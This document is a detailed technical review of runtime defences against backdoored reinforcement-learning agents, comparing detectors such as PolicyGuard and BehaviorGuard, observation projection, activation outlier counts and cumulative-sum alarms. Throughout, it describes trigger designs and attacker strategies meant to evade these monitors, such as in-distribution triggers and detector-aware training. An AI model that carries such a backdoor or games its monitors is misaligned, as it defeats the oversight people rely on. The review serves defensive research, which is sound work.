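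The detector may miss some triggered steps because the attacker's action is sometimes the one the agent would have chosen anyway. If a clean Breakout agent used its four actions equally often, this would be true of one triggered step in four. The detector missed 20 per cent of triggered steps in that game. If this explanation is right, many of the missed steps were harmless, at least at the moment they occurred. Reporting recall separately for steps where the trigger changed the action would test the explanation.

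### Attackers who know about the detector

Guo and Huang also considered attackers who know how PolicyGuard works and can use its model. In the humanoid race and You-Shall-Not-Pass, the attacker tried to make the agent's malicious behaviour look normal to the detector. The backdoor did not work at poisoning rates (roughly, the share of the training data that carries the attack) of up to 40 per cent, twice the usual 20 per cent. At higher rates it began to work, but the agent's normal play became much worse and its uncertainty scores rose well above the benign level.

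In Breakout, the attacker searched for a trigger that would get a less suspicious score from the detector. After the researchers refitted the detector's model, its AUROC against this trigger was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch. They suggest that the trigger suited only the original version of the model. They also note that the observation is only part of the evidence, because the malicious actions soon lead to situations that look unusual even without the trigger.

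Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker cannot achieve an effective backdoor, good normal play and a low uncertainty score all at once. The tests are too few to establish this. They cover one attack strategy in two games and another in a third, and the failure of these strategies does not rule out a better one. In the two-player games, training the backdoor failed at low poisoning rates, so the detector had nothing to detect. A hard-coded backdoor avoids that problem, but none of the tests combined one with an informed attacker.

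The experiments also tested a narrow range of triggers. A patch of random pixels never appears in normal play, and an opponent's random movements are probably very unlike it. None of the experiments used an in-distribution trigger like those studied in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*.

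## What do action probabilities and neuron activity reveal?

A defender who can read the agent's action probabilities or neuron activity has more evidence than one who sees only its observations and actions. Some runtime defences use action probabilities, some use neuron activity, and some use only observations.

### Comparing probabilities with their clean averages

BehaviorGuard, the defence by Yu and colleagues, uses the action probabilities. The defender first lets the agent play without triggers and records, for each action k, the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of its probability. At step t of later play, the detector computes a behavioural drift score:

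BDSₜ = ½ Σ ( (pₜₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε) )²

Here pₜₖ is the current probability of action k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that each of four actions has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Probabilities | Deviations in standard deviations | Sum of squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 7.2, −2.4, −2.4, −2.4 | 69.1 | 34.6 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

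The score on the clean recordings always averages about half the number of actions, which is 2 for this agent, because each squared deviation averages 1 by the definition of a standard deviation. A score of 34.6 is therefore very unusual.

The score measures departure from normal, not epistemic uncertainty. In Breakout, an agent has to launch the ball at the start of each life and at no other time. If it gives "launch" a probability of 0.99 at one step in a hundred and zero otherwise, that action alone adds about 50 to the score at every launch, more than the total score for the suspicious step in the table. Recording a million more launches would not change this. A Gaussian process could learn from the same recordings that launching is normal when no ball is in play.

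### An agent that is usually confident

The formula uses one mean and one standard deviation per action for the whole game. Because it does not compare the agent's probabilities with those in similar situations, a triggered step can go undetected.

An agent might always give one action a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, with each of the four actions being the most probable equally often. The mean probability of every action is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is now 0.42, and every clean step scores exactly 2. A step where a trigger makes the agent move left with a probability of 0.97 when it should move right also scores exactly 2.

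A defender could avoid this problem by training a separate model to predict the clean probabilities from the observation, then scoring each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's actual probabilities from the prediction. When the ball is falling to the right, the model would predict 0.97 for "right". The divergence would be about 4.4 nats for the triggered step and zero for a step that matched the prediction. This would require more training than BehaviorGuard, which only calculates averages.

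### Opposite effects in different games

Yu and colleagues compared the scores of clean and backdoored policies in Breakout and humanoid sumo. In Breakout, the clean policy's scores were tightly concentrated, and all three versions of the TrojDRL attack spread them out and gave them heavier tails. In sumo, the clean policy's scores were widely spread because the opponent's behaviour varied, and Wang and colleagues' attack concentrated them. Yu and colleagues think the scores became more concentrated because the backdoor imposes a fixed strategy.

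An alarm that looked only for widely spread scores would therefore suit Breakout but not sumo. For games with several agents, Yu and colleagues add a third measure, the density change rate. This estimates how common each score is, then averages how much that estimate changes from one step to the next. They tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes of each competitive game. The table gives the AUROC, followed by recall at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

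| Game | Original measures | Density change rate only | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.84, 52% | 0.93, 78% | 0.98, 92% |
| Sumo | 0.80, 45% | 0.90, 72% | 0.96, 88% |
| Ant race | 0.82, 50% | 0.92, 75% | 0.97, 90% |

The added measure clearly helps, but it is unclear how the detector computes any of these scores in the competitive games. Yu and colleagues describe the actions in these games as continuous, meaning the agent chooses a quantity, such as a force, instead of picking from a list. Their formula requires a probability for each action on a list, and they leave continuous-action policies to future work.

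They also claim that a backdoor leaves traces in the action probabilities when no trigger is present. If so, a high score might indicate a backdoored policy without showing that the backdoor is active. A defender with only the suspect agent would also have to compute the averages from that agent's own clean play. Those averages would already include the traces, so the defender would have to rely on the extra change that the trigger causes.

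### A verdict on the episode

BehaviorGuard uses the drift score in two ways, and its detection results come from the slower one. To judge an episode in a single-agent game, the detector:

1. Averages the scores over the episode.
2. Estimates how common each score is and calculates the share of steps with rare scores. A score counts as rare if its estimated density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in clean play.
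3. Expresses both results as standard deviations from their clean means, adds them, and divides by √2.
4. Flags the episode if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals in clean play.

About 5 per cent of clean episodes should therefore raise an alarm. Both measures are computed over the whole trajectory, so they can flag an episode only after it ends.

The share of rare scores could also fail to reveal a long attack, because the published algorithm estimates how common a score is from the episode under examination. If half of the episode's steps are triggered and have similar scores, those scores may not count as rare. The detector would then depend mainly on the average.

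Yu and colleagues report that BehaviorGuard tells whole episodes apart with an AUROC above 0.90 in each of four Atari games: Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Pong. This isn't directly comparable with Guo and Huang's average of 0.856, which is for single steps, because whole episodes are much easier to tell apart. If steps were independent and their scores normally distributed, a score with an AUROC of 0.60 per step would reach about 0.96 when averaged over 50 steps. BehaviorGuard's AUROC for single steps could therefore be anywhere in a wide range.

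### Replacing actions while the agent plays

The second use of the drift score works during play. The detector compares each step's score with the 95th percentile of clean scores. When five scores in a row exceed that threshold, the defence starts replacing the agent's actions, each with a probability of one half. It can do this before an action takes effect because the score depends only on the action probabilities.

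Waiting for five flags filters out isolated false alarms, but always lets the first four malicious actions through. Since an Atari agent can fail after about seven such actions, the defence may have only two or three steps left to act, and it misses about half of the remaining malicious actions.

Despite this, the agents recovered almost completely. The table gives average scores in the Atari games and winning rates in the competitive ones, each over 1,000 episodes:

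| Game | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, BehaviorGuard | Attack, SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 | 570.9 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 | 951.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 | – |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 47.2% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| Ant race | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 45.2% |

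SHINE, which retrains the agent, did better than BehaviorGuard in Breakout and Space Invaders, but BehaviorGuard did slightly better in Pong and the competitive games. In two cooperative tests, where one compromised agent can ruin a team's coordination, BehaviorGuard raised the win rate from 21.9 to 96.9 per cent in one and from 35.7 to 94.2 per cent in the other. It had little effect on performance when no trigger appeared.

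BehaviorGuard's advantage is larger against attacks designed to hide from other defences. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored. Against an attack that keeps its training rewards within normal bounds, as Rathbun and colleagues' does, BehaviorGuard restored 109 per cent, SHINE 72 per cent and BIRD 64 per cent. In another test, a patch appeared in each corner of the screen in turn over four steps, and the malicious actions began afterwards. BehaviorGuard restored 98 per cent, SHINE 88 per cent and BIRD 74 per cent. BehaviorGuard probably benefits here from examining the agent's output, because the screen may look normal by the time the agent misbehaves.

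The defence also takes little time to run. Collecting the clean averages took 18.8 minutes for 1,000 episodes. Playing 1,000 defended episodes took 16.2 minutes, about 18 per cent longer than without the defence. BIRD needed 1.3 hours in total and SHINE 6.8 hours, mostly to reconstruct triggers and retrain the agent.

### Why would a stored list of actions work?

Strangely, the defence ignores the current state of the game when it chooses a replacement action. The defender first records the most representative action, such as the most common one, at each time step of clean play. To replace an action at step 300 of a later game, the defence uses the action recorded for step 300. When the list runs out, the defence starts again from the first recorded action.

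Suppose at step 300 the ball is left of the paddle in 40 per cent of the recorded games, right of it in 35 per cent and directly above it in the rest. The stored action will be "left", which is wrong in 60 per cent of games. The list would be reliable if every game went the same way, but Breakout games evidently varied, since the clean scores had a standard deviation of 125 around a mean of 445. An attack also changes the course of a game, and the defence does not intervene until the fifth flagged step.

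Surprisingly, the defended agent scored higher in Breakout under attack (517.8) than without one (465.2). If the published spreads are standard deviations across 1,000 episodes, this difference is about ten standard errors, too large to be chance variation between episodes. Yu and colleagues attribute recovery above 100 per cent to "regularization effects", but BehaviorGuard does not retrain anything. The replacements might just break up the repetitive behaviour that the backdoor causes, in which case almost any action would work. Repeating the test with random replacements, or with "do nothing" every time, would show whether the stored list matters.

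Yu and colleagues varied the probability of replacement and found a clear improvement at values from 0.25 to 0.5. Higher values added little and risked unnecessary interventions. If the stored actions were usually right, replacing every malicious action should have worked best.

Unlike a stored list, *Plan2Cleanse* takes the current state into account. Once it has found a trigger, it uses Monte-Carlo planning during deployment, simulating possible continuations and choosing actions that lead to a high expected reward. The defender therefore needs a simulator that can start from the current state and enough time to run it at each step.

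### Attacks without a target action

Yu and colleagues found BehaviorGuard less stable against untargeted attacks, in which the trigger causes erratic behaviour instead of one particular action. One possible reason is that the drift score can miss such behaviour. If the trigger makes all four actions equally likely and each has a clean mean of 0.25, the score is zero, its lowest possible value. Erratic behaviour may also fail to produce five flags in a row.

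However, the published returns do not show a clear weakness. Under untargeted attack, the defended agents scored slightly lower in Breakout (495.4) and Space Invaders (760.3) than under the strongest targeted attack, but slightly higher in Seaquest (1,668.8) and Pong (20.0). The untargeted attacks also did much less damage to undefended agents. In Breakout, the undefended agent scored 212.5 under the untargeted attack, compared with 33.1 under the targeted attack.

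An attacker who knew about the detector could exploit the same gaps, for example by training the triggered behaviour to resemble ordinary confident play. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who try to minimise drift to future work. They also acknowledge that the clean averages may need recalibration when the agent is updated or meets new opponents.

### Removing the trigger from the observation

Some defences need no access to the policy's workings and examine only what it observes. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed projecting each observation onto a "safe subspace". The defender collects clean observations, finds the directions in which they vary most, and discards everything in the other directions before the agent sees the observation:

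ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

Here s is the observation, μ is the clean mean, and the columns of U are the directions to keep. The distance between s and ŝ can also serve as an alarm, because it measures how much the projection removed.

Suppose an observation has two sensor readings that are always equal in clean play. The safe subspace is then the line on which they are equal. If the true readings are (2, 2) and a trigger adds (1, −1), the agent would receive (3, 1), but the projection restores (2, 2). The distance removed is 1.41, so the alarm can also fire. If the trigger instead adds (1, 1), the result is (3, 3), which is already on the line, so the projection changes nothing and the alarm score is zero.

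*ORAN-DEFEND* measured this effect in an agent that manages a mobile network from eight signal measurements over the last 20 time steps. With triggers confined to the discarded directions, the projection restored the agent's full performance against four attacks, and the alarm had an AUROC of 0.98 or more. The researchers then let the triggers alter the measurements freely. The second column gives the part of the trigger's length that lies in the discarded directions, and the third gives the part that survives the projection, which follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

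| Attack | In discarded directions | In kept directions | Performance restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

For the last three, the alarm's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, and for TrojDRL the triggered observations often had lower alarm scores than the clean ones.

An autoencoder, which can learn curved patterns, did much better on the same observations. This neural network learns to compress and reconstruct clean observations, and it restored between 94 and 100 per cent of the lost performance against all four attacks. It was trained only on clean data, so a real defender could train one too. A second network distinguished triggered observations from clean ones perfectly, but that result is less useful because the network appears to have learned from labelled examples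 of both.

The projection also requires clean data. When 10 per cent of the data used to find the safe directions contained triggers, recovery from the unrestricted BadRL attack fell from 99.9 per cent to zero.

### A missing brick in Breakout

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used a specially designed trigger to show the weakness of safe-subspace projection. The trigger, a single missing brick in the middle of the wall in Breakout, was in-distribution, which by their definition means that an attacker must also be able to cause it on purpose.

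The projection removed a conventional trigger, a small square in the corner of the screen, and the agent's score recovered to above its normal level. The score did not recover when the trigger was the missing brick. More clean samples did not help, and keeping more directions made only a minor difference. This is probably because bricks disappear in every normal game, so their pixels vary a great deal in the clean recordings and the projection keeps them.

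The researchers say the brick could plausibly be missing, but also that the game's mechanics make this practically impossible. The ball normally has to break through other bricks to reach one in the middle. A model trained on which patterns of missing bricks can occur might detect the hole as abnormal, as the autoencoder did with altered signal measurements. Whether a trigger counts as in-distribution therefore depends partly on how well the defender models normal observations.

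Projection also has practical drawbacks. It took Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis several days to run, longer than training the agent. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it was faster but reduced the agent's normal Breakout score from 445.3 to 212.2. They used only ten clean episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, which may have been too few because the safe subspace cannot have more dimensions than there are recorded observations, and four frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers.

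### Counting neurons outside their normal range

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis looked for evidence of a trigger in the policy network's activations instead. They used a different game, in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The grid contains a wall of lava with one gap, which lies across the agent's path, and a separate row of three lava squares. The positions change in every episode. When the row and the wall form a cross, a backdoored agent walks into the lava. According to *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post about the project, the cross counts as in-distribution because the random layout can produce it naturally.

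The researchers trained a benign agent and a backdoored one for 60 million frames. Without the trigger, both succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers recorded the 256 units of the backdoored agent's policy network in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. Some units' activity differed significantly. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger, because a clean network would probably also respond differently to the goal and to lava. Comparing the trigger's cross of lava with harmless arrangements of lava would have been more informative.

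Their detector learned only from clean play:

1. It records the activity of 64 units in 10,000 trigger-free episodes.
2. For each unit, it finds a normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
3. In a new episode, it counts the activations that fall outside these ranges.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, it flags the episode.

With the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, the detector flagged 92 per cent of the episodes with triggers and 3 per cent of those without. Each unit normally falls outside that range 4 per cent of the time, so the threshold has to allow for an average of 2.6 outliers among the 64 units in a clean step.

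The researchers tried nine combinations of lower and upper limits, each with 80 thresholds, and highlighted the combination that performed best on episodes with known triggers. A defender has no such episodes and could choose the settings only by their false-positive rate. This advantage probably does not explain the whole result, because most of the nine combinations had an AUROC above 0.95.

The more important limitation for runtime use is that the detector classifies whole episodes. Once the agent has seen the cross, it heads for the lava, which it normally avoids, so some of the unusual activity could come from the agent's new position, not from the trigger. Bentham's Gaze suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to its human driver as soon as a trigger appears. That would require the detector to recognise the trigger from the first few steps. The activations are available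 at every step, so researchers could test this by counting outliers one step at a time and measuring the detection delay.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) later developed further attacks in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* and tested them in six Atari environments. One of them, InfrectroRL, evaded two leading defences. They also showed that a backdoor can be added after training, so a defender cannot rule one out by supervising training.

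### What does more access add?

A monitor may need fewer steps to detect an attack if it has access to the agent's action probabilities. Suppose an agent normally moves left a quarter of the time, but a trigger raises this to 97 per cent. If the monitor has only the moves, one move to the left is weak evidence of an attack, because it is about 3.9 times as likely under the trigger as in normal play. Three in a row are about 58 times as likely, if the steps are independent. With the probabilities, the monitor can detect the change at the first step. When an agent can fail within about seven steps, detecting the attack two or three steps sooner is valuable.

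Activations contain at least as much information as the action probabilities, because the network computes the probabilities from them. They might also reveal a trigger that leaves the current move and its probability unchanged, because some units may still respond to it. Detection is difficult, however, because hundreds of units vary for harmless reasons, and an attacker who controls training could try to keep the relevant ones within their normal range.

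This additional evidence is useful only if it comes from the part of the agent that makes the decision. With a hard-coded backdoor, the network's activations and probabilities might look normal throughout the attack. But a defender who can read the probabilities could compare them with the agent's moves. If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.01 and the agent moves left three times in a row, something outside the network is probably choosing the moves.

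The published scores cannot show how much each kind of access helps in practice, because the tests differ in too many ways:

| Evidence | Test | Unit of the verdict | In-distribution trigger tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | Guo and Huang, seven games | Step | No |
| Action probabilities | Yu and colleagues, Atari and multi-agent games | Episode | No |
| Activations | Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, lava grid | Episode | Yes |

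A fair comparison would use the same backdoored agents and clean recordings for all three, and score every step. It should include the missing brick, because an observation monitor might not detect it and would have to rely on the agent's response. It should also include hard-coded backdoors, where a network monitor may have nothing to detect.

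## Why score every step, and how do the scores become an alarm?

A complete episode contains far more evidence than a single step, so a defender who can wait until the end will usually get a more reliable verdict. SHINE learns from finished episodes, so it can protect the next episode but not the current one.

The fastest attacks Guo and Huang observed caused failure after about 7 malicious steps in the Atari games and 10 in the two-player games, so an attack must be stopped before then. Atari agents commonly make about 15 decisions a second, so seven steps take less than half a second.

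SHINE's effectiveness is also in doubt, even as a repair method. Yu and colleagues found that it reconstructs patches accurately but struggles with the complex sequential triggers of competitive games. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's official code did not match the published performance on Atari games, even after several emails with SHINE's first author. This doesn't prove that the original results are wrong, but a defender should test SHINE before relying on it.

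PolicyGuard can score a step as soon as the agent has chosen an action, so a defender could in principle block that action. At the rates reported for Pong under the Q-Incept attack, it flags 75.3 per cent of triggered steps and 10.1 per cent of benign ones. If its errors at different steps were independent, it would miss all of the first four triggered steps in 0.247⁴, or 0.4 per cent, of attacks. A defender who acted on every flag would therefore usually respond within the first four triggered steps, but would also act on many false flags.

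### Most flags would be false

If a benign 200-step episode averages about 20 false flags and the errors are independent, the chance that it has none is less than one in a billion. An alarm that fires on a single flag would therefore go off in almost every clean episode, so it cannot be used to tell attacked episodes from clean ones.

The share of flags that are right, called precision, also depends on how common triggered steps are. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and one in 1,000 is triggered. The detector flags 753 of the 1,000 triggered steps and about 100,900 of the 999,000 benign ones, so only 0.74 per cent of its flags are right. The same calculation for other rates gives:

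| Share of steps that are triggered | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% |

The first row corresponds to a test set with equal numbers of triggered and benign steps. Every row uses the same detector, and its recall, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same because they do not depend on how common attacks are. If one step in 1,000 is triggered, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10.1 to 0.075 per cent, with no loss of recall, for half of the flags to be right.

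In practice, the defender doesn't know the true rate. Most agents probably have no backdoor, so every flag on them is false. Even a backdoored agent may run for months before anyone uses the trigger. If operators see thousands of false flags in that time, they will probably have stopped paying attention by the time a real one comes.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

A simple remedy is to raise the alarm only after several consecutive flags, as BehaviorGuard does with its five-step rule. Assuming independent errors at PolicyGuard's rates, the chance of flagging all of five given benign steps is 0.101⁵, or about one in 95,000. But the chance of flagging all of the first five triggered steps is only 0.753⁵, or 24 per cent.

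The detector gets further chances if the attack continues. The table shows how the rule's length affects both kinds of error, again assuming independence:

| Consecutive flags required | Clean 200-step episodes with an alarm | Attacks detected by the 7th triggered step | Attacks detected by the 10th triggered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
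| 3 | 17% | 80% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 56% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 36% | 54% |

Guo and Huang do not give recall or false-positive rates for the two-player games, so the last column applies Pong's rates to those games' longer deadline. Under the five-flag rule, the average wait for an alarm is almost 13 triggered steps, which is longer than either deadline. Three or four flags look like a better compromise, although with three, about one clean episode in six would still raise a false alarm.

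### Why the false alarms would be more common than this

Errors at neighbouring steps are very unlikely to be independent, so false flags come in clusters. If the ball enters a rare part of the screen, it usually stays there for several steps, and all of them will look unfamiliar. A strange observation can also affect later scores through the memory of PolicyGuard's recurrent network.

Suppose the detector still flags 10.1 per cent of benign steps, but after flagging one, it has a 0.8 probability of flagging the next. The chance that it flags all of five given consecutive benign steps becomes 0.101 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1 per cent, which is almost 4,000 times the earlier figure. A clean episode would contain an average of 1.6 runs of at least five flags, so the five-flag rule would raise a false alarm in most clean episodes.

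Clustering also affects the detection of real attacks. If a flagged triggered step were followed by another flag 90 per cent of the time, the detector would flag all of the first five triggered steps in 49 per cent of attacks instead of 24 per cent. But its misses would cluster too, and in the extreme case, where it flags either every step of an attack or none, it would miss a quarter of attacks, however long they lasted.

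Guo and Huang do not report how PolicyGuard's errors cluster, so their results can't be used to calculate how well a rule that requires several flags would perform. To measure its false-alarm rate, a defender would have to run the complete alarm rule on new clean episodes and count how many raise an alarm. If 3,000 clean episodes pass without one, the defender can be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 1,000. This is feasible in a simulator, since PolicyGuard already needs 20,000 episodes for training. Estimating how often the rule detects real attacks is harder because it requires examples of triggered behaviour.

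### Adding up the evidence

A rule that requires consecutive flags resets after a single miss, discarding the evidence from earlier flags. Four flags in five steps are strong evidence of an attack, even if the unflagged step is in the middle.

Sequential tests avoid this waste by keeping a running total. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two explanations of the data as they arrive. A flag is about 7.5 times as likely at a triggered step as at a benign one (0.753/0.101), while the absence of a flag is about 0.27 times as likely (0.247/0.899). The test adds the natural logarithms of these ratios, so each flag adds 2.0 to the total and each unflagged step subtracts 1.3. It stops when the total is high enough to conclude that there is an attack or low enough to rule one out.

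Wald's test assumes that the same explanation holds from the first observation onwards. However, an attack can begin in the middle of an episode, after a long benign period has pushed the total far below zero. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give it in this form:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

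Here eₜ is the score at step t, ν is its average in normal operation, and k is a small allowance that keeps harmless variation from building up. The alarm fires when gₜ reaches a threshold. With a particular choice of score, this procedure adds the logarithms from Wald's test and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

Here is how the total develops when the detector misses the third step of an attack:

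| Triggered step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

With a threshold of 8, the alarm fires at step 6. A rule that requires four flags in a row could not fire before step 7. If errors are independent, this cumulative sum detects 66 per cent of attacks by the seventh triggered step and 90 per cent by the tenth, compared with 56 and 74 per cent for the four-flag rule. The cumulative sum raises a false alarm in about 2.5 per cent of clean episodes, compared with 1.8 per cent for the four-flag rule.

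The cumulative sum is therefore a better way to combine PolicyGuard's flags, but it still fails to detect a third of attacks by the Atari deadline. It is also vulnerable to clustered flags because it counts five flags caused by the same rare position as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Anomalies that look normal one step at a time

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, make a broader case for accumulating evidence. They point out that earlier detectors for agents judged each step's score separately, and that researchers had mostly tested them with noise that was independent from step to step or with constant changes such as different gravity. Real faults often persist and follow a pattern, as when dust on a robot's camera causes the same error in one reading after another.

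To imitate such faults, Nasvytis and colleagues used noise that depends on its own past:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The new noise value Yₜ is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a fresh random amount εₜ. With φ = 0.95, one of the illustrated values, the noise drifts slowly up and down. A single value may look ordinary, so a detector has to examine the sequence to find anything wrong. A trigger made of an opponent's ordinary movements presents a similar problem.

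Their detector, DEXTER, treats each part of the observation as a time series. It calculates many statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between values a few steps apart, and passes them to isolation forests. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to points that end up alone after only a few splits. A second version, DEXTER+C, applies a cumulative sum to the scores. Nasvytis and colleagues report that DEXTER outperformed existing detectors and that DEXTER+C significantly reduced the number of steps needed for detection.

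The argument for accumulating scores is sound, but it is weaker when the deadline is so short. Over hundreds of steps, even a tiny excess at each step will eventually add up to the threshold. To reach a threshold of 8 within seven steps, the score has to exceed its allowance by an average of 1.14 per step. A subtle anomaly would not produce an excess that large, so a cumulative sum is more useful against slow attacks than against those that make an agent fail as quickly as possible.

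### A detector that ranks well but fires late

*OOD-RL-Bench* shows how much a detector's ranking ability can differ from its speed. Mittag and colleagues took one trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine kinds of fault at step 166 of a 500-step run. These included noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics, but no backdoors. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs and tested them on 20 runs with each kind of fault.

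PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, was the best at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.874. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Several neural networks each produce a range of possible next states, and the score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest of these predictions. The score is therefore high only if all the predictions are far from the actual next state.

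Despite its high AUROC, PEDM took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. The researchers recorded the full 334 steps when a detector never fired, so PEDM probably never raised an alarm in many runs. The cause was the threshold, which they had set at the highest score in a separate set of clean data. Suppose clean scores are usually about 1 but once reached 10. A fault that raises the score to 5 would score higher than almost every clean step, which gives a high AUROC, but would never set off the alarm.

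A simpler detector based on time-series statistics had a slightly lower average AUROC than PEDM, 0.839, but an average delay of 49 steps. For the fault that made the spacecraft's movements larger than normal, the AUROCs were similar, 0.927 for PEDM and 0.899 for the simpler detector, but PEDM's delay was 297 steps and the simpler detector's was 27. A defender who chose by AUROC alone would have picked PEDM, even though it rarely raised an alarm in time.

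The same researchers later compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*). They set most thresholds less strictly, at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and PEDM's average delay was only 12.5 steps. The main comparison used four of the nine faults, so the two delays are not directly comparable, but the less strict threshold probably explains much of the difference.

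Some of PEDM's early alarms may have been false alarms that happened to come after the fault began, which makes its faster alarm less impressive. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5 per cent of clean steps, and a detector that fired at random on 5 per cent of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps after a fault. Clustered false alarms would take longer to arrive by chance, so the size of this effect is hard to estimate. Delay is informative only alongside the number of false alarms per clean episode.

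The same issue may explain why the later test contradicts Nasvytis and colleagues on the value of a cumulative sum. DEXTER+C was slower, taking 132 steps on average to DEXTER's 46, but it also had a much stricter limit on false alarms. Its threshold was based on the highest total in each clean episode, so only about one clean episode in twenty should have raised an alarm. DEXTER's threshold allowed alarms on one clean step in twenty, or about 25 in a 500-step episode. A fair test would allow both the same number of false alarms per episode.

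The researchers also measured how averaging scores over time affects their own detector, ACTI, which compares how predictable each transition is forwards and backwards. At medium fault severity, averaging over the last 20 steps instead of using only the latest raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Four extra steps hardly matter in a 500-step landing, but in an Atari game they would use up more than half of the time before failure.

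### Dynamics models look for a different problem

Even a fast version of PEDM might be poor at detecting backdoors. Because it takes the agent's action as an input, it can predict the consequences of a bad action as well as those of a good one. If a trigger makes a Breakout agent move its paddle away from the ball, the paddle still moves as the game's rules dictate, so the prediction error stays low. The detector might flag a patch that suddenly appears on the screen, but it would be unlikely to flag an opponent's physically possible movements.

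The later test by Mittag and colleagues included a detector designed to address this gap. It ignores transitions and measures how far each combination of state and action is from those in clean runs, which is closer to what PolicyGuard does. It ranked tenth of the 15 detectors, with an AUROC of 0.862 and an average delay of 60 steps. But these benchmarks use faults in sensors and controls, so they don't test whether a detector can recognise a bad choice in a normally functioning environment, which is the ability that matters most here. They are therefore more useful for deciding how to measure detectors than for choosing one to use against a backdoor.

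PEDM also has to wait for the next state before it can score an action. By then the action has taken effect, so PEDM could intervene on the following step at the earliest.

### Scores that rise without any fault

Another lesson from *OOD-RL-Bench* is that comparing scores from before and after a fault in the same episode can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 1 to 5 during every episode because the later stages are harder to predict. If a fault begins a third of the way through and has no effect, every step after it will still score higher than every step before it. The detector would get a perfect AUROC of 1 even though its scores did not respond to the fault.

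Mittag and colleagues avoid this with matched-time evaluation. For each faulty run, they also make a clean run from the same random seed, then compare the two runs' scores at the same time step, such as step 300. In the example above, the two scores would be equal, so the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

The correction lowered the AUROC of one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, from 0.901 to 0.539. When the researchers labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty, its AUROC was still 0.812, so most of its apparent success came from telling late steps from early ones. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. In the later test with 15 detectors, eight significantly distinguished "faulty" from "normal" steps in runs that contained no fault.

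A defender can also correct for this drift in the detector itself. The later version of the benchmark records the average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of ACTI's clean scores at each time step, and measures how unusual a new score is for that point in the episode:

zₜ = |scoreₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Compared with using one average for the whole episode, this raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.009 but shortened its delay by about 16 steps.

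### Could timing have affected PolicyGuard's results?

Guo and Huang's tests may have a similar problem, although this is an inference from their method that no one has demonstrated. An attack has a 20 per cent chance of starting at each step, and only its first four steps are counted, so about 85 per cent of the triggered steps would fall within the first ten steps of an episode. If the benign steps came from anywhere in 200-step episodes, only 5 per cent of them would be that early.

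Under those conditions, a score based only on the step number, with earlier steps scoring higher, would have an AUROC of about 0.97, well above PolicyGuard's average of 0.856. So if PolicyGuard's variance is naturally high at the start of an episode, part of its measured success could come from timing.

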